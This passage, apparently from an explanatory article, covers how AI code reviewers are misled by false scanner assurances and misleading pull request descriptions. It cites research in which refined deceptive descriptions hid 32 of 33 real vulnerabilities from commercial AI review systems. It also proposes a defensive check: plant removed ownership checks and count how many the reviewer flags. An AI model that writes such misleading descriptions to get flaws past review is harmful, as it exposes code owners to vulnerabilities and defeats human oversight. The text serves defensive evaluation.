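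Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. It worked better to check each of the scanner's assurances in a separate request and then show the model which ones were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. True assurances barely improved accuracy, so a team would probably lose little accuracy by having its AI reviewer read the code without them.

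Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Trusting the Tool* cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in commercial use by writing misleading pull request descriptions and repeatedly refining them. An AI reviewer should therefore assess the code before it receives the author's description, even when the author is the team's own agent.

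Engineers need to learn to rely on AI reviewers, since the company in He's study could no longer review everything by hand, but they should also learn which flaws a particular reviewer catches. They could remove the ownership check from copies of several features, mix these with intact versions, and count how often the AI reviewer flags each. If it fails to flag most of the removed checks, people should keep reading the files that contain access rules.
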